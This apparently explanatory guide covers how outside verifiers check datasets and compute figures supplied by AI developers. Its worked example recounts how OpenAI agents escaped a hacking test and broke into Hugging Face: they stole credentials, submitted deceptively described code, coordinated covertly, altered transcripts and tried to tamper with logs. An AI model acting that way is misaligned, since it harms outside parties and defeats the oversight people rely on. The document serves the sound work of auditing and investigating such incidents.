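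The verifier also needs to find out why each defect occurred. Several missing records may have the same cause, such as a server whose logs never reached the central store, and the verifier can then check everything from that server. A developer might call a missing record a one-off, but the international sampling standard lets auditors treat a defect as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after they have done extra work and are highly certain that it doesn't represent the rest of the records.

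The number of defects a verifier can tolerate depends on how it will use the dataset. In a PCAOB example, an auditor who relies heavily on a control might tolerate failures in 5% of cases or fewer, while one with other evidence might tolerate 10% or more. A verifier estimating how often agents make harmless formatting errors could probably accept 5% of records missing, but one checking whether any agent had broken into a hospital's network could not.

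### Covering rare but serious records

A simple random sample can miss serious events. Suppose an index lists 10,000 events, of which 20 are severe, and the developer has left only 10 events, all severe, out of the supplied dataset, so 0.1% of events are missing. A random sample of 299 events from the index would include none of the missing ones about 74% of the time. The verifier would then correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of events were missing, but would not know that half of the severe events were among them.

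The verifier can solve this by stratifying, which means dividing the index into groups and sampling each separately. It could trace all 20 severe events and a random 299 of the other 9,980. This adds only 20 events to its work and is certain to reveal the 10 omissions. Auditors treat very large transactions similarly. The PCAOB tells them to examine individually any item for which the risk of relying on a sample is not justified.

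Results from one group of events don't apply to another. If a dataset is missing 5 of the 20 severe events in a 10,000-event index, and 6 of 300 sampled from the rest, the estimated number missing is 5 + 2% × 9,980, or about 205. That is roughly 2% of the index, but a verifier that published only this figure would hide that 25% of the severe events were missing.

Stratifying works only if the verifier can recognize serious events from the index. If the developer assigned the severity ratings, it could have rated a break-in as minor. The verifier can instead group events by facts that are harder to dispute, such as whether an agent contacted an outside network, used someone's password, or kept running after staff told it to stop. The verifier can also trace every event that an outsider complained about.

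### When the index has the same blind spots

Tracing measures how much of the index is in the supplied dataset, so it can't reveal events that are missing from both. Suppose 100 incidents took place, but 20 happened while the logging service was down. If the index and the dataset both depend on that service, the verifier will trace all 80 incidents in the index to the dataset and conclude that the dataset is complete, when it contains only 80% of the incidents.

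Let c be the share of all events that are in the index. Let m be the share of those that the verifier would find in the dataset, and u the share of events outside the index that the developer supplied. Then:

true completeness = cm + (1 − c)u

If the index covers 60% of events, and the dataset contains 95% of those but only 30% of the others, the dataset is 69% complete. Tracing indexed events to the dataset would show 95%, however large the sample. The two figures agree when the dataset contains the same share of indexed and unindexed events.

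Even an index from outside the company can miss the same records that the company's dataset misses. Police reports leave out minor crashes that nobody reported, and Tesla's data tend to miss minor crashes too. Checking whether the crashes in police reports appear in Tesla's data would therefore probably overstate how complete the data were for crashes of all kinds.

When comparing two lists of events, a verifier can trace the entries to their sources and identify what could cause an event to be missing from both. It can then add a list compiled in a different way. For instance, a network provider's traffic records would still show an agent's connections if the developer's logging had crashed. Capture–recapture methods use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many events are missing from both, but they too need the lists to be reasonably independent.

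With the developer's permission, the verifier could also create a few events itself. For example, it could have agents make harmless but forbidden connections at times that only the verifier knows, then check whether the supplied dataset includes them. Because the verifier knows exactly what happened, it doesn't need anyone else's list of events. The test shows only whether the developer's systems captured and supplied events of that kind, and agents that try to hide their actions may leave fewer records.

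### Errors by AI tools that search or classify records

Verifiers increasingly use AI to read records that are too long or numerous for people, but the AI makes mistakes. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyse the transcripts. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a graph, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two datasets.

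The model's summaries also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, but the summary didn't make the deception clear. A verifier who relied on such summaries to count malicious acts could undercount them. METR's staff checked what they could by hand, but short passages made little sense without their context, and the tools had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

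To measure a classifier's errors, people need to read a random sample of the records it flagged and another of those it didn't. Suppose it flags 3,000 of 100,000 transcripts as harmful. The verifier's staff read 300 of the flagged transcripts and judge 240 (80%) harmful. They also read 1,000 of the other 97,000 and find 10 (1%) harmful.

| Group | Transcripts | Harmful in the hand-checked sample | Estimated harmful |
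|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 240 of 300 | 2,400 |
| Not flagged | 97,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 970 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 3,370 |

The classifier therefore found about 2,400 of 3,370 harmful transcripts. This share, 71%, is its recall, and the 80% is its precision. The best estimate of the overall harmful rate is 3.4%, slightly more than the 3% that the classifier flagged. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged sample, which contained only 10 harmful transcripts. The 95% interval for the harmful rate among unflagged transcripts is about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the classifier could have missed about 470 to 1,780 harmful transcripts, and its recall could be between 57% and 84%.

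A verifier that hand-checked only the flagged transcripts would know the tool's precision but not its recall. Reading 299 unflagged transcripts and finding nothing harmful would still leave recall uncertain, because the upper limit of 1% on the share that are harmful allows for 970 missed transcripts. Overall accuracy is even less informative. If 3.4% of transcripts are harmful, a tool that flags nothing is right 96.6% of the time. If the tool scores each transcript, the verifier can read more of those just below the cut-off, where missed cases are likely to be most common, and weight the results by the number of transcripts in each score range.

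A second AI tool may not catch what the first one missed. If two reviewers each miss a share p of harmful records, with correlation ρ between their misses, the share that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p), according to Ghanem and Al-Bander. When each misses 20%, two independent reviewers together miss 4%, but with a correlation of 0.5 they miss 12%. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of AI reviewers is worth no more than two independent ones. Tools built on the same model are likely to make correlated errors, and a tool that shares a model with the agents under investigation may have the same blind spots. About 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR used to analyse them, and METR could not rule out that its tools had lied.

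People who check the sample by hand should not see the tool's labels first, and two of them should label some of the same records independently. If they often disagree, the category may be too vague for anyone to apply. METR's classifier was especially unreliable at distinguishing agents' attempts to trick an automated scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR combined the two categories in a graph.

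The size of the hand-checked sample also limits what the verifier can claim. METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed them and checked its results against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Even if all 20 actions had been chosen at random and their times had matched, the check could have ruled out only error rates above 14%. A verifier that changes its prompt or model after seeing such results needs to measure the errors again on new records, because it will have adjusted the tool to get the old ones right.

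## A worked example: the transcripts of the July 2026 OpenAI incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can hack software. Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done, using data the company supplied. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, who worked with them under contract, was from the nonprofit Redwood Research. They calculated that the transcripts OpenAI first supplied probably covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI checked, agreed, and gave them far more transcripts.

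### The terms

On 29 July, METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed to their misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym. The other six closely match questions METR had already published as a guide to such investigations.

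The agreement left out three other topics from METR's guide: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how their behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR had said the central questions were what motives lie behind misbehaviour and how they originate in training and deployment. The researchers could therefore study the agents' reasoning but not its origins. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and repairs.

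OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that an agent first gained administrator access to an internal server on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts and Hugging Face's own account both show the agents losing access on 13 July, which supports the end date. METR could not confirm the start date, because nearly all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. Only one was from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the server and erased the agents' earlier messages. For the days before that, METR relied on an *attestation*, a formal statement from OpenAI that no critical steps were missing, which METR could not check.

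The researchers could read the logs only at OpenAI's offices. They could ask for datasets but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a high-level description of the scope and terms. It also commented on the drafts, and METR changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced the assessment, which made it difficult to withdraw quietly.

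### How the dataset grew

The researchers started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board where the agents had coordinated. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the board, with 1.2 million entries. The copy arrived late on 31 July, the last day of the planned visit. In their draft of 1 August, the researchers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how OpenAI had put the datasets together or what was missing.

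On 3 August, METR sent OpenAI a detailed list of data that would help show whether METR had seen all the relevant activity. METR was also willing to go ahead with the existing data if it could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose this option, saying that the full data would take substantial extra time to reconstruct.

OpenAI invited the researchers back on 5 and 6 August so they could ask how it had selected the data. They learned that the roughly 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion. They also tested how much of the attack those transcripts covered, and warned in their next draft that the transcripts probably covered only a minority of it. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and reached the same conclusion. On 12 August, it invited the researchers back again.

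This time METR specified what it would need to verify that a larger set was complete, and OpenAI agreed to provide most of it. On 15 August, the researchers received 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had searched ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July for the message board's address. A verifier can understand and rerun a search like this much more easily than one based on a long list of suspicious signs.

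The two sets overlapped, and METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in total. By subtraction, about 180 of the original 285 were in the new set and about 100 were not. In some of those 100, the agent may have shown signs of intrusion without mentioning the board. Keeping both sets gave METR some protection against missing transcripts that only one of the searches would find.

OpenAI could have refused to supply more than the 285 transcripts. But METR would then have published a warning that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, and readers might have assumed the worst about the rest. That prospect may have encouraged OpenAI to share more, as Milgrom's theory of disclosure would predict. OpenAI's staff may also have wanted a more accurate report.

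### Tracing messages to transcripts

METR tested whether the set of transcripts was complete by tracing messages from the agents' message board to the transcripts. The server kept each message whether or not OpenAI supplied the transcript of the agent that wrote it. METR drew messages at random, excluding files, and had an AI tool search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. If the tool didn't find the agent, either the transcript was missing or the search had failed.

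In early August, METR drew 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The tool traced 3 of the 15 to their authors among the 285 transcripts. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more carefully and traced 6. For its own test, OpenAI drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to their authors. Allowing for authors that the search had missed, OpenAI estimated coverage at roughly 30%.

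Once METR had the larger set, it drew another 100 messages, this time on any subject. The tool found the exact action that produced 93 of them. For another 6, it found the agent but not the action, and for 1 it found neither.

| Test | Messages matched | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 transcripts, METR's search, attack messages | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| 285 transcripts, OpenAI's longer search, same messages | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
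| 285 transcripts, OpenAI's larger sample, attack messages | about 75 of 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300 transcripts, agent found, all messages | 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.6% to 99.97% |
| About 1,300 transcripts, exact action found, all messages | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86% to 97% |

These intervals use the same binomial calculation as the upper limits for traced events, but allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.

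From 3 matches out of 15, METR could barely conclude that the transcripts covered less than half of the attack messages, and from 6 it could not rule out that they covered more than half. OpenAI's sample of 300 settled the question. The smaller test was still useful, because if the transcripts had covered 95% of the attack messages, the chance of 6 or fewer matches out of 15 would have been less than one in a million.

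The change from 3 to 6 matches also shows how much the result depends on the search. Stopping too early makes a dataset look less complete than it is, and accepting false matches makes it look more complete. In the later test, METR told its AI tool to try again with creative methods if it failed, which could have produced some false matches. The 93 exact matches are the easiest to check because each identifies a specific action that a person can look up.

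METR concluded that agents in the final dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of relevant activity on the board. That fits its best estimate of 99%, but the sample alone is also consistent with a figure slightly below 95%. The estimate is less precise for messages about the attack. If 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack, as in the earlier sample, and all 15 matched, the 95% interval for those messages would start at 78%. METR could have narrowed that interval by sampling attack messages separately.

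An agent's transcript may not include all of its activity. Three of the messages without an exact match were posted between half an hour and three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. Two others came from a period missing from one agent's transcript because its container had reset. (METR gives a total of six such messages, but its breakdown lists seven.) METR therefore estimated that the dataset included slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

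METR also used another method to estimate how much activity the resets had erased. It calculated 7.5%, judged that too high, and settled on 3% to 4%. OpenAI redacted METR's reasons for lowering the estimate as intellectual property, so readers can't check whether the reduction was justified.

### Agents the test could miss

Because METR sampled messages rather than agents, an agent that wrote few messages had little chance of affecting the result. About 1,200 agents wrote roughly 63,000 messages, not counting files, an average of more than 50 each. Suppose OpenAI had left out another 100 agents that wrote five messages each. Their 500 messages would be 0.8% of the total, and a random sample of 100 messages would include at most one of them about 81% of the time. So METR could have matched 99 of 100 messages even with 100 agents missing.

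The test also could not detect agents that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. OpenAI selected the 1,196 transcripts by searching for the board's address, and METR tested them with messages from the board, so such agents would have appeared in neither the transcripts nor the messages. Hugging Face's server logs could have been a better way to find them, though it might have been hard to match a request to a particular agent.

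The relevant part of OpenAI's server held about 20 million entries, but METR received only the 1.2 million that began with the two letters the agents used to mark their messages. To check the index, METR and an OpenAI researcher examined the other 18.8 million and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. METR could not rule out that agents had deleted or edited messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. It found attempts to do so, but none that succeeded, and thought it unlikely that deletions or edits had materially changed the copy.

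Agents also exchanged messages outside this board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorized messages agents sent through the same software. METR's understanding was consistent with that estimate, though it did not investigate carefully. If the board held 95% of the messages, and the transcripts contained 90% of those and none of the others, they would cover 85.5% of the total. The true figure is probably higher, since agents that used the board also used the other channels. METR also found signs of communication outside the software, but believed it was a small share.

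### What only the fuller data revealed

The fuller data helped most in understanding how the agents worked together. To follow a request from one agent to another, the researchers usually needed both transcripts. If each transcript had an independent 30% chance of being in the dataset, both would be there 9% of the time. If the chance were 95%, both would be there about 90% of the time. For a chain of three agents, the chances of having all three transcripts are about 3% and 86%.

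After their visit on 5 and 6 August, the researchers could sort messages into basic types but were still unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. With the fuller data, they traced large projects in which agents divided up the work and recruited others. One coordinator, part of whose name the researchers had earlier mistaken for a stage of a project, sent hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with it, so the estimated share among all agents is 30%, with a 95% interval of 15% to 49%. Cotra told The New York Times, in a report reprinted by The Indian Express, that the researchers learned about the agents' complex organization only on their last day at OpenAI.

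Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of the agents' aims also "shifted greatly" when they obtained the fuller data, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). Early accounts described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, but METR concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer would judge them.

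The evidence for this conclusion includes an AI tool's analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. The tool labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30. METR did not have time to inspect these labels closely. The 100 agents were not a random sample of the roughly 700 attackers, and those that joined earlier may have had different motives.

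It was also only with the fuller data that METR discovered that agents had altered some entries in about 7% of the transcripts.

A larger dataset also makes it easier to find rare behaviour. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening. It found between three and six real examples, and none of those agents alerted anyone. A random sample of 285 transcripts would have had a 23% to 48% chance of including none of these examples, depending on how many there were.

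METR did not repeat all its earlier analyses on the full dataset. It used only 10 to 30 transcripts to study whether agents understood that the hacking was outside their task. Many clearly understood this, and METR found none that considered the hacking an intended part of the task. But even in a random sample, finding no such agent in 30 transcripts would rule out only rates above about 10%, and finding none in 10 would rule out only rates above 26%.

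### What METR could not test

The most serious activity may have happened after the period covered by METR's transcripts. OpenAI reported that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. Platformer points out that OpenAI says little about this. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The New York Times that the cluster compromise was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. METR had no transcripts from those days, so it could not check whether agents had used their new access to change earlier records.

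METR could not run the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it and restricted access to it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use the model either, and there may be good security reasons for this. METR believes that impossible tasks, which made up an estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym, pushed agents towards cheating. The transcripts support that explanation, but METR could not test it directly by giving the model a solvable task, or clearer instructions, and seeing whether it still cheated.

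METR's AI tools, which Wijk called "very credulous", may also have made errors that nobody found. METR ran 12 searches for particular kinds of behaviour across the full dataset, but did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the tools' errors, but that people could not have read so much material in six days.

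METR's larger check of its reconstructed times shows how selection can affect a verifier's own tests. METR had estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. To test this method, it hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where estimating was easy. The method was less reliable in sparse stretches, and the worst estimate was wrong by about nine hours. METR warned that some times could be off by hours, which matters when the order of events is used to work out which agent started something.

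### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published a 38-page technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR published. It spans May to July and includes activity before and after the period METR covered, such as early signs that OpenAI staff saw in May. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have led it to respond earlier.

The two reports overlap, but METR's does not verify OpenAI's. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming OpenAI's claims was outside its scope. OpenAI used METR's assessment in its own analysis, so where the reports agree, they are not always independent sources. OpenAI also had advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, help validate key findings.

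The reports sometimes give different figures. METR writes that an agent found two working credentials for Hugging Face accounts on 10 July, while OpenAI writes that an agent found 14 that day. They may have counted different things. For example, OpenAI may have counted all the credentials an agent found, and METR only those it tried successfully. A verifier who compared the reports before publication could have asked OpenAI to explain the difference.

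Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. METR's agreed questions covered the instructions, and METR reports that the instructions clearly told agents to use only one specified weakness in the target software. But METR summarizes the instructions rather than reproducing them in full, so readers can't judge the wording themselves.

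### How independent was the investigation?

Jackson and Ford give OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders, but object that a company with so much at stake decided who would investigate and what they would see. They also criticize the size of the effort, in which three people spent six days on more than a thousand very long transcripts. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejects the argument that intellectual property makes deeper access impossible. She told The New York Times that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the companies behind them also have secrets.

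The terms also concerned US Senator Blumenthal (2026), who asked OpenAI in a letter of 9 September whether it had restricted access to any information for the audit. He also requested a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorization. Such a list would help show whether there was a wider pattern, a question METR had agreed not to investigate.

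METR acknowledged, as it had in its pilot report, that wanting good relations with AI companies affected its judgement on drafting and redactions. It had also been wary of discouraging companies from inviting investigators after future incidents. Still, it stood by its substantive conclusions. It praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and supplying more data on request, and called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations. OpenAI said it would use what it had learned to support such investigations better.

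The critics' case is strongest on scope, because the dates OpenAI set and the agreed questions prevented METR from finding out how typical the attack was, what caused it, or how far the agents later got inside OpenAI. Their case is weaker on the events METR did study, because METR chose its own random messages, discovered that the dataset was seriously incomplete, and published the results. Redactions and METR's wish for good relations could still have softened its account, but they don't account for the tracing results, which reflected badly on OpenAI's original selection.

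Cotra has also argued that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily. This investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation until the end. The agreement gave the researchers no power to demand the remaining transcripts, so if OpenAI had not invited them back on 12 August, they would have had to publish with about 30% of the attack messages traceable to a transcript.

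## Checking figures on computing power

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or multiplication. The total determines which models the strictest AI laws cover, so a developer that understates it may avoid having to supply many other records. Outsiders can check the total more easily than most of what developers report, because the operations require chips, time and electricity, which other companies bill for.

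### The legal thresholds

If a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the EU's AI Act presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and so classes it as a systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP.

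New York's law originally covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million in computing power, and models distilled from them (trained to imitate them). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment removed the cost test and the rule on distillation. The cost test would have given verifiers a second figure to compare with invoices.

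Many new models are well above the EU threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. If a model is at five times the threshold, a 20% error in its compute total has no legal effect. A verifier can therefore focus on models that developers report as just below a threshold.

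California may make its threshold easier to check. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and each year after. The law directs the department to aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

### Which work counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed rules for counting computing power. Under them, developers should count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, with several listed exceptions.

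| Work | Counts towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining (the main run on a very large dataset) and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer then discards | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
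| Exploratory research and failed data-generation experiments | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model used for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |

Whether an abandoned run counts depends on what the developer kept from it. If the developer discarded the weights and kept only what its staff learned, the run need not count. But if the developer went back to a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that had taken 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP and trained it for another 2.4×10²⁵, the total is 3.6×10²⁵, although the final job's log would record only 2.4×10²⁵. A verifier therefore needs to know which earlier weights the final model started from.

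The state laws are less specific than the EU's rules. California's law counts later changes to a model as well as the original run, but doesn't mention synthetic data or abandoned runs. A developer that used 8×10²⁵ FLOP for training and 3×10²⁵ to generate synthetic data that it kept private would have a total of 1.1×10²⁶ under the EU's rules. On a narrow reading of California's law, the developer's total would be 8×10²⁵, which is below the state's threshold. A verifier should record which rules a figure follows before comparing it with another figure.

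The European Commission asks developers to report the total to two significant figures and describe how they estimated it. They can use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report 8.0×10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true total was 1.04×10²⁵. If the reported figure is between about 7.7×10²⁴ and 10²⁵, the true total could be above 10²⁵, so the verifier should ask for the developer's assumptions, which the Commission expects developers to document.

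### Estimating the total in two ways

The first method starts from the model. For many language models, training compute is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the numbers the model learns), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it processes in training. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. Training a model with 4×10¹¹ parameters on 1.5×10¹³ tokens therefore takes about 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP. For comparison, Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that Austria's regulator RTR puts Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8×10²⁵.

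D, the number of training tokens, has to include repeats. One model in the Commission's examples trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. A verifier that counted the dataset only once would get less than 1% of the correct total.

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the running time in seconds, and H is each chip's peak speed. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieve on average. Suppose the developer used 20,000 chips with a peak of 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, the chips together perform about 7.9×10¹⁸ operations per second, so 3.6×10²⁵ operations take about 53 days.

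If the cloud provider's bill shows that the developer rented the cluster for 120 days, 67 of those days (56%) are unexplained. At the same utilisation, the chips could have done another 4.6×10²⁵ operations in those 67 days, enough to train a second model larger than the declared one.

The explanation could be innocent. The chips may have sat idle during repairs, repeated work after crashes, run small experiments or served customers. But the developer may also have trained the declared model on more tokens than it reported, generated data that it left out of the total, or trained another model. Since some of these uses count towards the total and others don't, the verifier needs job records for the 67 days, not just a general explanation.

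The developer might instead reply that training took all 120 days because the chips ran slowly, which would mean utilisation of about 18%. The verifier can test this against the training log, because the cluster would process about 3.3 million tokens per second at 40% utilisation and fewer than half as many at 18%. Smaller differences in utilisation also change the result, since the declared run would take 70 days at 30% and 42 days at 50%. The unexplained share of the 120 days could therefore be between 42% and 65%.

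One of the Commission's own examples shows how much the two methods' results can differ. For an unnamed language model with a billion parameters, the Commission multiplied 370,000 chip-hours by the H100's peak speed, assumed 50% utilisation, and got 6.5×10²³ FLOP. The first formula gives that total only if the model was trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the examples. A verifier using only one method would have missed this discrepancy, which probably arose because utilisation was well below 50% or the chip-hours included other work.

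### Where the factor of 6 fails

The Commission accepts the 6 × P × D formula only for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are sparse, using only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Suppose such a model has 10¹² parameters but uses 5×10¹⁰ of them per token, and trains on 1.5×10¹³ tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 9×10²⁵ FLOP, but counting only the active ones gives 4.5×10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold. The verifier therefore has to check the number of active parameters in the model's code or configuration.

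Reinforcement learning causes the opposite error, an underestimate. The model writes many attempts at a task, and the developer trains it on some of them. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, whether or not the developer trains on it. Suppose a model with 4×10¹¹ parameters generates 10¹³ tokens and trains on 10¹² of them. Generation takes 8×10²⁴ FLOP and training takes 2.4×10²⁴, for a total of 1.04×10²⁵. Applying the formula to the training tokens alone would give less than a quarter of the total. Generation also tends to use chips less efficiently than training, so the verifier should estimate the hardware time for each separately.

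The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in a passage, which becomes significant when passages are very long. The hardware estimate depends on the number format, because chips such as the H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts an operation in either format as one FLOP, so a verifier that assumed the wrong format could be off by a factor of about two.

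### Selective totals and outside evidence

Reporting only the final run is probably the simplest way to understate a total. Bills from cloud providers can reveal this. In the example, the bill would show 57.6 million chip-hours, of which the declared run accounts for 25.3 million. But the bill doesn't cover chips the developer owns or rented elsewhere.

Splitting the work between companies is harder to detect. The Commission counts work that others do on a developer's behalf, but a separate company that modifies the model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For example, if one company trains a model with 9×10²⁴ FLOP and an unrelated one adds 2.5×10²⁴, the total of 1.15×10²⁵ is above the threshold. But the first company stayed below it, and under the one-third rule alone, the second isn't a provider. California's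 law combines the revenue of affiliated companies but doesn't expressly combine their computing.

To find work split among companies, a verifier has to look beyond the company that filed the report. Cloud bills and chip purchases for all its affiliates and partners would show which of them had enough capacity to contribute, and contracts or transfers of model weights might link their work. Satellite images could reveal a large unreported data centre, but not which company used its chips or for what.

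A total can also fall below the threshold if the developer leaves out the computation used to generate training data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7×10¹⁰ parameters on 1.5×10¹³ tokens, which takes 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP. Some of those tokens came from a larger model with 4×10¹¹ parameters. The larger model generated 5×10¹² tokens, and the developer discarded most of them. Generating them all took another 4×10²⁴ FLOP, so the total is 1.03×10²⁵. Generating training data uses computing power in much the same way as answering customers' questions, so the verifier is unlikely to be able to tell the two apart using cloud or electricity bills. The verifier would do better to compare the number of tokens the larger model produced with the number sent to customers.

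Electricity use can help show whether a cluster was busy. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts when working and 0.4 when idle. The 20,000-chip cluster would use about 81 gigawatt-hours if it worked for all 120 days, but only about 48 if it was idle after the 53-day run. The AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation that covers both energy consumption and computing resources, so the Commission could compare the two.

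| Outside source | What it can help settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | How many chips an account rented, and for how long | What they did, and whether the developer had others |
| Chip purchases | The most computing a company's own chips could have done | When the company used them, and what it rented |
| Electricity use | Whether a site was busy or mostly idle | Which customer or model used the power |
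| Satellite images | Whether a large site exists, and its rough size | Which chips are inside, who uses them and for what |

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the requests as covering safety, security, outside evaluations, copyright and summaries of training data, but doesn't mention compute totals.

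### Proving how a model was trained

A verifier can also check the training itself. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a method called proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves checkpoints throughout training, along with a record of the data used between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, the verifier rejects the record.

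The verifier can repeat a random sample of the run instead of the whole thing. Suppose the developer divided the 53-day run into 1,000 segments and falsified 100 of them. Repeating 29 random segments would give the verifier a 95% chance of including at least one false one, and would take about a day and a half on the same cluster. But the verifier would have to be allowed to use the developer's weights and training data, which the developer may regard as its most valuable secrets.

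*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) broadened the idea to any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier that certain data produced a model, and called this "proof-of-training-data". In one of the paper's methods, the developer commits in advance to a random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training, so that the developer can't later pick choices that fit a false record.

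Another of their methods relies on the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting data it has just trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data the developer claims to have used just before it, the claim is probably false. In experiments, their procedures caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all the known attacks on proof-of-learning.

These methods are better at testing whether the declared data were used than whether the declaration is complete. *Training Witnesses* (2026) points out that statistical methods can usually show only that a model did train on certain data, and presents a way to prove that it did not. Cryptographic proofs of the training process offer stronger guarantees, but they require a lot of computation, and several work only for tiny models.

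Choi and colleagues' protocol also doesn't work if the developer can't specify all the data before training starts, as in reinforcement learning, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). Synthetic data is another problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a developer could secretly bring in extra computing through inputs it presents as training data. A verifier could confirm every step of the training and still not know how much computing went into producing the data.

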